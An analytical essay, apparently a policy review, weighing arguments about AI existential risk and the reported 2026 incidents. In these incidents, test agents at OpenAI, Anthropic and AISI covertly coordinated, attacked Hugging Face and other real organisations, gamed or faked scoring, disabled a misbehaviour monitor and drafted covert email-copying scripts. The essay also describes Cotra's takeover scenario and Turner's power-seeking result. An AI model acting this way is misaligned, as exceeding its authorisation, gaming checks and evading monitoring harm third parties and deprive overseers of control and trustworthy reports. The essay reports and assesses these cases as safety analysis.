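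His point that no explosion had occurred was fair when he wrote, but his figures support it less than he thinks. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. He calculated the smooth curve that he presents as the observed record from the growth in computing power, using a formula that links computing power to performance. The curve would therefore have stayed smooth even if models had begun to improve themselves by other means. He also quotes a review by McKenzie and colleagues that is missing from his reference list.

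Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, described in the previous section, rose faster in 2024, but the increase does not look like an explosion. El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 cannot rule out later acceleration.

He argues that sixty years without an explosion should make people more sceptical. That is right in principle, but how much more sceptical depends on how likely an explosion was by now if the idea is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the idea a 20% chance of being true. If it implied a 50% chance of an explosion by now, the absence of one should lower the 20% to about 11%. But for most of those sixty years, no machine could do AI research. If the chance of an explosion by now was therefore only 5%, the estimate should fall only to about 19%.

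More importantly, the four premises do not include an intelligence explosion. Ordinary progress, paid for and directed by people, could produce a system capable enough to be dangerous. Without an explosion, people would probably have more warning, which affects whether they could stop a dangerous system.

### Whether the goals will differ from those intended

A system could end up with the wrong goal in two main ways. The first is specification gaming, in which the system satisfies the literal instruction but misses its purpose. Hadshar describes an AI that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. Because it scored points for hitting targets along the course, it learned to circle and crash repeatedly instead of finishing the race. A more serious case was an algorithm that American healthcare providers used to identify the sickest patients. Its developers had trained it to predict costs,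 and because less money was spent on Black patients, it rated them as healthier than they were.

By 2023 researchers had collected more than 70 examples of specification gaming, and the newest models still do it. AISI tested five of them on cyber tasks with clear rules, and all five broke the rules without being prompted to. Claude Mythos Preview did so least often, in 7.8% of runs, and GPT-5.4 most often, in 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026). One model tried to get into AISI's testing infrastructure after a set-up mistake made its task impossible. AISI adds that "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

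AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, but training methods seemed to matter a good deal. This complicates the older evidence from an experiment, cited by Hadshar, in which more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal, sometimes suddenly. If training matters more than capability, the problem need not grow as models improve, and developers may be able to reduce it.

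The second way is goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right-hand corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Hadshar found the evidence for goal misgeneralisation weak. The examples came from demonstrations, had harmed nobody, and did not prove that the agent had a goal, because researchers could see only its behaviour.

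El Louadi accepts that models have faults but considers them all ordinary engineering problems. He says models state falsehoods because they complete patterns too confidently, and are biased because their training data is biased. They also flatter their users, which he calls the opposite of the cold, calculating machine described in the warnings. He writes that rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude, but cites no measurements.

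Some evidence supports his optimism about safeguards. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. But they still found a way around every system's rules, and these rules protect mainly against misuse.

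Flattery is a poor example for El Louadi's case. A model that has learned to please people when its developers wanted it to be accurate has learned something other than what they intended, which is all the second premise requires. El Louadi's argument about scale is stronger. As Hadshar points out, a wrong goal could do enormous damage only if it was subtle enough for people to trust the system with something important and then diverged drastically once they had. Small divergences have been observed, but it is still conjecture that one will be both hidden well enough and large enough to do such damage.

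### Whether systems will gain resources and resist correction

The third premise has the strongest theoretical support. Whatever a system's goal is, money and computing power will probably help it reach that goal, and being turned off will stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals will adopt many of the same intermediate ones.

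The computer scientist Alex Turner and colleagues have proved that, in a broad class of mathematical models of decision-making, the best policy for most possible goals keeps more options open. For example, an agent might be able to stop at once and get outcome A, or carry on to a point where it can choose between B, C and D. If each of the four is equally likely to be the one it values most, carrying on is the better choice three times out of four. Being switched off closes nearly all of an agent's options, so most goals give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

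The theorem's weak point is the word "most", because it counts all the goals an agent could have, while developers train systems towards a small and carefully chosen part of that range. An assistant that valued stopping when asked would have no reason to carry on. Hadshar reports that later proofs cover agents that make imperfect decisions and agents that learn their goals in training, so the result does not depend on an ideally rational machine. But no proof can show which goals a company's training will produce.

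In 2023, Hadshar found no convincing example of a real AI system seeking power. Some language models had produced statements about wanting to acquire resources or avoid shutdown, but they could have been imitating their training data. Transformer reports that by the end of 2025, success rates on AISI's tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence that any had tried spontaneously. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI saw early signs of autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments and saw no spontaneous harmful behaviour.

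In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software or suppliers it trusts. Agents have also exceeded their authority outside simulations, most notoriously when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that July.

This is closer to the third premise than anything in Hadshar's review. A model that takes access nobody gave it is doing on a small scale what the theory predicts. But the simulated attacks don't show a model gathering power for a long-term aim of its own, or resisting its operators' attempts to correct it. Predicting those behaviors from the attacks requires the reasonable but contestable assumption that models will still tend to take unauthorized access as they take on longer tasks and have more to lose from being switched off.

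### Whether people will fail to stop them

Hadshar did not review the evidence for the fourth premise, and there is little to review. Yet this premise separates an expensive accident from a catastrophe. The best-known case against it is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without slipping out of human control. They reject the habit, shared by utopians and pessimists, of treating AI as if it were "a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025), but they do not play down its impact.

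Narayanan and Kapoor argue that inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and adopting those products happen at different speeds. A laboratory can produce a startling result in months, but hospitals, courts and power companies will take much longer to rely on it, and can check it as they go. A system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, and one that followed instructions too literally would fail at that stage. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. For catastrophic risks, they recommend making society resilient to failures and attacks, whatever their source.

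Slow adoption is a good answer to scenarios where people hand critical systems to an untested AI. It is a weaker answer to an attack, because a criminal or a runaway agent needs only one copy of a capable model, however slowly hospitals are buying it. Defenders, however, depend on adoption. AISI's simulations went from weakly defended networks to a hardened one between April and December 2026, and few organisations replace their security systems in eight months. Slow adoption can therefore widen the gap between attackers and defenders that resilience is supposed to close.

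Trials in less important work would reveal faults that appear there, but not a goal that differs from the intended one only when the stakes change, which is what goal misgeneralisation would look like. AISI's experiments also suggest that asking a model about its conduct isn't a reliable check. According to The Decoder, the models described their own cheating as wrong in fewer than half of cases and often presented it as permitted.

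However, AISI discovered the cheating, and the model that tried to get into its infrastructure failed. At present, people can usually notice and contain this sort of behaviour. Both sides are guessing about whether people could still do so with a much more capable system.

It is hard to say what result would settle the matter for Narayanan and Kapoor. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes their position and the belief in superintelligence as rival worldviews, each of which can seem almost tautological to the people who hold it. They also warned that readers who came round to their view after a disappointing model, GPT-5, might not have understood it. This is consistent, but it means that an impressive model would be unlikely to change their minds. Their opponents can be just as hard to persuade. A 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*,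 attributes their essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, which has no bearing on whether it is true.

### Whether the evidence has grown since 1950

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that there was "no more evidence now than there was in 1950" that AI would pose existential risks. She thought people were extrapolating from chatbots that seemed human, and compared their belief to religious fervour.

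If Whittaker meant direct evidence of an AI system bringing humanity to the brink, there is still none today, just as there was none in 1950. Karina Vold, who takes the risk seriously, concedes that arguments about such unprecedented events have to be theoretical. But researchers can test some of the premises of those arguments, which they couldn't do in 1950 because there were no capable learning systems to test them on. By 2023 researchers had recorded dozens of cases of specification gaming and developed a formal theory of power-seeking, so Whittaker's claim was already too strong. It has become harder to defend since, because models now work towards an objective for days and sometimes break rules to reach it.

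A more careful version of her objection is that all the premises must be true, so evidence for two or three is not enough. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey openly hostile to the sceptics, answer that AI already does harm and that "the right machine, in the wrong hands, is a disaster". That is a reason to worry about misuse, but it doesn't address the objection about loss of control. A better answer is that the objection shows only that the conclusion is less certain than its weakest premise, not that there is no route.

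New evidence about current models may do little to settle the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about AI risk. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about present facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, broadly agreed about the current state of the technology, but LeCun expected gradual progress with time for countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thought there would be no second chance. The guests on one podcast are not a representative sample. Still, if the two sides differ mainly in this way, another benchmark record will persuade few of them, and evidence about how well people recover when an AI system gets out of control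 should be more persuasive.

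## What the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 show

Before the summer of 2026, arguments about loss of control were mostly about the future. From July onwards, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents they were testing had targeted real organisations or people without permission. Even sceptics such as Ng accept that this happened, so the dispute is now partly about how to interpret it. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* that two cases did not establish an industry pattern, but that "the risk is no longer hypothetical". Unauthorised attacks by AI agents have now happened, but a catastrophe caused by such agents remains speculative.

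### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was using tens of thousands of agents to test how well several of its models could break into software, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI meant to keep the agents offline and apart from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

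The tests ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. By 19 July they had also gained full control of a group of research computers inside OpenAI. OpenAI discovered the activity that day through a security alert, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported a break-in.

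If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents used the message board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined. That rate isn't a fair estimate for OpenAI's agents in general, because agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to use the board.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers to their tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had reached those answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some that it was unethical, but this very rarely changed what they did. A few declined to take part. No agent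 alerted a person, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some entries, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the scorer.

This investigation is the best outside evidence, but it was narrow. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates and agreed the questions with them. They looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July, and did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had joined the attack.

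### Six runs in 141,006 and ten in 122

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations across six of these runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

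Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate is that low mostly because the models rarely came across a real system. Their behaviour once they did is more informative, and it differed among the three models. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, reasoned that it was not, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The newest, an internal test model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with more advanced models behaving better, though it warns that three cases prove little.

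AISI's *Incident Report* gives a much higher rate. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and running them without the developers' cyber filters. It found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

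In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Most of the actions belonged to one agent's sustained effort, and later agents picked up material it had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible. But AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

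### Warning shot or engineering problem

OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It took the attack as evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. Bhavdeep Kang, a columnist for The Free Press Journal, goes further. She treats the incidents as science fiction becoming reality and links them to Stephen Hawking's prediction that AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate. The incidents are not evidence for that prediction, because none of the agents involved redesigned itself.

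Ng told his audience in New Delhi that the Hugging Face incident was a matter of "engineering problems to be solved", NDTV Profit reports. He credited OpenAI with taking the security of its agents more seriously since then. He also said that nobody blames the hammer when a person dents a wall, and warned that companies have an incentive to plead "my rogue AI did it". He is right that the companies should answer for the damage, but the hammer is a poor comparison because nobody at OpenAI aimed its agents at Hugging Face.

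An October editorial by Bloomberg, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, attributes the incidents to oversight and engineering flaws that known security practices can mitigate. There is good evidence for this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, it found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company had used the incident to improve its monitoring.

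In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers take a position between alarm and dismissal. They claim no expertise in AI but have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic claims. They see little evidence that the agents acted "of their own volition". They think training rewarded undetected cheating, and the agents then applied what they had learned to impossible tasks in a badly secured environment. They compare such tests to flying a prototype aircraft to its limits. They still think AI could cause catastrophes short of extinction, mostly through people using it, and they note that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

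Their explanation is plausible and close to OpenAI's own. The company found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run for the research model, and that the training then reinforced it. But if rewarding cheating is enough to produce an attack on another company, the behaviour could return wherever training rewards success and developers fail to notice how a model achieved it. The comparison with test flights is also too favourable, because test flights don't normally damage other people's property, and the unauthorised messages began during ordinary training in May, weeks before the July tests.

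### What happened after the fixes

If ordinary engineering faults caused the incidents, incidents should become rarer and milder as companies repair those faults. If the cause was something more general in how companies train agents, new kinds of incidents should appear after companies prevent the old ones.

In the first days of July, before OpenAI understood what was happening, its security team blocked one route to unauthorised access and rebuilt the affected service, which also wiped the agents' messages. By 8 July the agents were online again and had a new message board. This is weak evidence against engineering fixes in general, because the team was fixing a security fault and did not know that agents had been cooperating through it.

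By late August, OpenAI had announced much broader changes. It isolated its research systems more strictly, required monitoring of more of its training and tests, and began rewarding models for stopping safely when a task was impossible. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training of its most capable models. Later that month it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

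Ng could fairly count the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as a success, since a manufacturer that finds a fault in testing should ground the aircraft. But the decision also means a newer model still had a version of the fault that mattered in July.

OpenAI continued to disclose incidents through the autumn, but their number is weak evidence of whether its fixes worked. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under a new disclosure policy. A company that looks harder and publishes more will report more incidents even if its agents are improving. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covered two that OpenAI rated "critical" and had discovered only months after they happened. Those two may well date from before the August changes, so they are better evidence of slow detection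 than of failed repairs. The published count also depends on what OpenAI chooses to reveal. Reuters, not OpenAI, revealed an incident on a German wiki forum, according to *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026). In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 incidents, Inc. Russia reports. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety.

Two of the autumn disclosures are more informative because they concern the safeguards themselves. In October, as Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, OpenAI revealed that agents had disabled a system for detecting their misbehaviour. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) names the model in one case as GPT Sol 6.1, which, judging by its number, is newer than the Sol model in the July attack. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed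 that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the company thought the behaviour might stem from a safety measure, training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in text, but was uncertain.

According to the published accounts, none of these later events did nearly as much damage as was done in July, as the engineering reading would predict. But agents kept exceeding their authority in new ways after the August repairs, which fits the warning-shot reading better. Improved containment seems to have limited the harm without removing the agents' tendency to overstep their authority.

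### Whether an engineering problem can also be a loss of control

An incident can be both an engineering fault and a loss of control, as when a nuclear reactor runs away. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI itself concluded the breach was a failure of alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) as much as of security.

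Stuart Russell told a conference in India in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. Whether he is right depends on how strictly one defines the term. In July the agents acted against OpenAI's wishes, and the company did not stop them for more than a week because it had not realised what they were doing. It began shutting down the test runs the day it found out. If loss of control means that operators cannot stop a system even when they try, this was at most an early sign of it. But according to Hindustan Times, a United Nations scientific panel counts any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, and the July attack easily meets that definition.

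The disagreement is over whether known methods will be enough. They probably are for isolating a test environment or switching on a monitor, but nobody has a proven method for getting a model to stop when it has recognised that an action is out of bounds. The newsletter againstmoloch describes the leading companies' plans as training models to have good character, using AI to supervise other AI, and watching for deception. It reports that Geoffrey Irving, a researcher formerly at AISI, thinks this combination could work, and adds that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

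### Learning from failure, as aviation did

Ng's main argument for confidence is the history of aircraft. He said engineers never learned to control them perfectly but came to control them pretty well by repeatedly finding and fixing problems, and that AI is now in the middle of the same process. This is a good description of how most technology becomes safe, but the process works only if people notice the failures, find their causes and survive them.

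A plane crash is hard to miss, but OpenAI's agents exchanged unauthorised messages for two months before the company understood the scale of the problem, even though its staff had seen some of the activity in late May. Aviation also has independent accident investigators with legal powers, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). OpenAI's outside investigators worked by invitation, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out how short a period the company asked them to study. A commenter on the LessWrong version of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, demanded "NTSB-level access" for a neutral party, by law if necessary. METR has asked for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies would work, according to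 The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In November, OpenAI began a pilot that gives four outside groups access to experimental models and training data, though Inc. Russia reports that the company can still withhold material. The pilot brings AI closer to Ng's model, but it leaves OpenAI with a control over what investigators see that an airline doesn't have after a crash.

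Surviving the failures is harder to guarantee. A plane crash kills at most the people on board and some on the ground, and the industry learns from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers need 80 serious failures to learn how to make agents safe. If one in a million of these failures is irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible failure among the 80 is under 0.01%, and Ng's method is fine. If the rate is one in a thousand, the chance is about 8%. The incidents of 2026 were all recoverable, but we can't tell from them which rate is closer to the truth.

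According to the newsletter againstmoloch, Scott Alexander argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but readily reacts to them, so campaigners should press for early action only where waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late. He thinks this is true of loss of control, but would let cyber and biological risks play out before pressing for action. The newsletter objects that biology is too dangerous to wait for. The response to the events of July partly supports Alexander's view of public reactions. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its own work and more than 100 companies signed a letter about AI-powered cyberattacks. The July events also suggest that loss of control may give more warning than Alexander fears, if people can see it.

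### The distance from these incidents to extinction

Ajeya Cotra, one of the July investigators, doubts there will be another warning as clear. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within about six months, frontier agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might compromise the company's monitoring and draw later models into the operation, and the hidden group could end up in control as companies, governments and armies handed over more work to AI. She argues that the agents in July were trying to fool a scorer, and could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people.

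Her point about stealth is serious, especially now that agents have disabled a monitoring system. The "50%" describes how the incident felt to her and can't be checked against any scale. The July agents had not secured their own survival. Activity on their message board fell sharply when many of the runs ended at once, apparently for unrelated reasons, and Hugging Face then locked out most of what remained. A commenter on the essay suggested a simpler explanation than "rogue agency", which is that communication and concealment are useful to a system that tries very hard to finish a task. That makes such a system dangerous, but it gives no reason to expect a plan to take over a company, let alone the world.

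The incidents support one premise of the power-seeking argument, that capable agents will sometimes take access nobody gave them. None of them is direct evidence that AI will cause human extinction. Nobody died, and the agents were trying to do well in tests. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and no agent is known to have prevented people from shutting it down once they had decided to. The incidents also provide almost no evidence on whether people could stop a far more capable system. Ng's one-in-10-million estimate for extinction should now be higher if it relied on agents staying within their limits, but he has little reason to change it if it relied on people always being able to regain control.

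## Deciding when the probability is unknown

Ng put the risk of extinction at one in 10 million over a century. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave an estimate about a million times higher for just the next decade. Gulf News reports that he wrote on X, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and put the risk at more than 10%. He was backing up Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from the company. Such a wide gap between two people who know the technology this well is reason to question whether these numbers mean anything. But a government still has to decide what to do, and some rules for deciding depend on the probability much less than others.

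### What people have estimated

Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade but gave no number, and "could" fits almost any probability above zero. This statement was soon conflated with Hubinger's. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives a chance of more than 10% "this decade", but in the article itself Hubinger refers to the next ten years.

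Other well-known researchers supported the warning. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% did not seem an unreasonable estimate. He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

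Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026) suggests in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that an "availability cascade" may be part of the explanation. Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use that term for a belief that seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the warning.

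Surveys depend less on who is in the news. AI Impacts has asked researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on the 2,778 responses to its 2023 round. The group ran the next round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer had doubled in a year.

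The Forecasting Research Institute tried a slower method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks made forecasts, worked in teams, and competed for prizes by explaining their reasons well. Hadshar wrote a summary of the AI results with the institute. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the institute's most recent figures, from a different panel polled in May and June 2026. The figures are for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and they depend on how fast AI progresses up to 2030.

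| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2100 | 0.38% | Hadshar |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2100 | 3% | Hadshar |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% | Portfolio |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% | Portfolio |
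| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Death of more than 10% of people | 2100 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Death of more than 10% of people | 2100 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |

These numbers are hard to compare because a future in which people survive but machines permanently run everything would count in the AI Impacts surveys and not in the tournament. Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In 2023 the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. As that paper's title suggests, language models now give a similar answer to the researchers', but they learned from what people have written, so this is hardly independent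 confirmation.

The estimates also depend heavily on who answers. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and it thinks people at the leading AI companies were underrepresented. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% when the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered nearly the same question. The median was probably that high because worried people are more likely to attend such events. Wording matters too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, and in the 2024 round the median date for AI outdoing humans differed by 56 years depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations.

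Another expert study gives much higher numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts about 24 areas of risk. For 18 of these areas, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years if things went on as they were. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be about 85%. The risks surely overlap, so the experts' answers don't imply a figure that high. But the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI event that kills only 50 people or does $100 billion of damage at no more than 25% by 2031. An event with a lower threshold should be more likely, so at least one of these groups is badly wrong. People may give higher numbers when they consider risks one at a time.

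### Whether the numbers mean anything

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentages like Hubinger's were "absolutely unscientific". Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest argument for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They have no objection to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but they think governments should not rely on the results, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and expressing a guess as a percentage does not provide one.

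An insurer can justify a probability by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers (the reference class). Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction by AI has no useful reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Astronomers have never seen a huge asteroid impact, but they can justify a probability for one because they have observed thousands of small impacts and have a physical theory that links size to frequency. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI and the institutions that govern it.

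That leaves the forecaster's track record, which Narayanan and Kapoor assess by imagining two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same unless it is below 1%, and then reports 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The first is the better forecaster, but detecting this reliably from their scores would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Their forecasts differ only on the small share of events with a probability below 1%, and by less than one percentage point, so luck on all the other events affects their scores far more. An excellent record on elections therefore can't show whether someone who gives extinction a 1% chance should have said one in a million.

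The tournament's early results support this. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had been settled, and participants' accuracy on them did not correlate with their views on existential risk. The results also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's passing suggestion that anyone who must trust these numbers should trust the superforecasters'. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, against 24.6% for the experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

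Forecasters can underestimate AI progress without underestimating its danger, but the superforecasters treated the two as related. In a survey after the tournament, their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when the institute told them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. One popular scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to round up. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are also reasons to expect underestimates, but find them less persuasive and leave them out because, they argue, the people who want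 restrictions have to prove their case.

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised the related objection that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Hubinger's estimate nearly fails that test, because humanity's survival to 2036 is the outcome he already thought most likely. Someone who began by giving equal odds to a 10% risk and practically no risk would, after ten years of survival, still give the 10% view a 47% chance of having been right. But Ng's one in 10 million is just as hard to refute, so if the objection rules out the high estimates, it also rules out the low ones, and with them the claim that the risk is negligible.

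The philosopher Huw Price replies to objections of this kind in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that people have to derive them from experts' qualitative judgements. Decision-makers have to use these rough estimates because doing nothing is also one of their options. A government that ignores a risk because nobody can quantify it acts as it would if the risk were tiny.

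Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They want governments to adopt policies that help across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. But they conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know that if the uncertainty is so deep. This is a good question, and they postpone the answer to a later instalment.

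### The break-even probability

A government that doesn't know the probability of a catastrophe can still work out how high it would have to be to justify a given measure. Suppose the measure costs C and cuts a possible loss L by a fraction r. If the loss would otherwise happen with probability p, the expected benefit, which is the probability-weighted average over all outcomes, is p × r × L. The measure is worth its cost when this exceeds C, so it breaks even at p = C/(rL).

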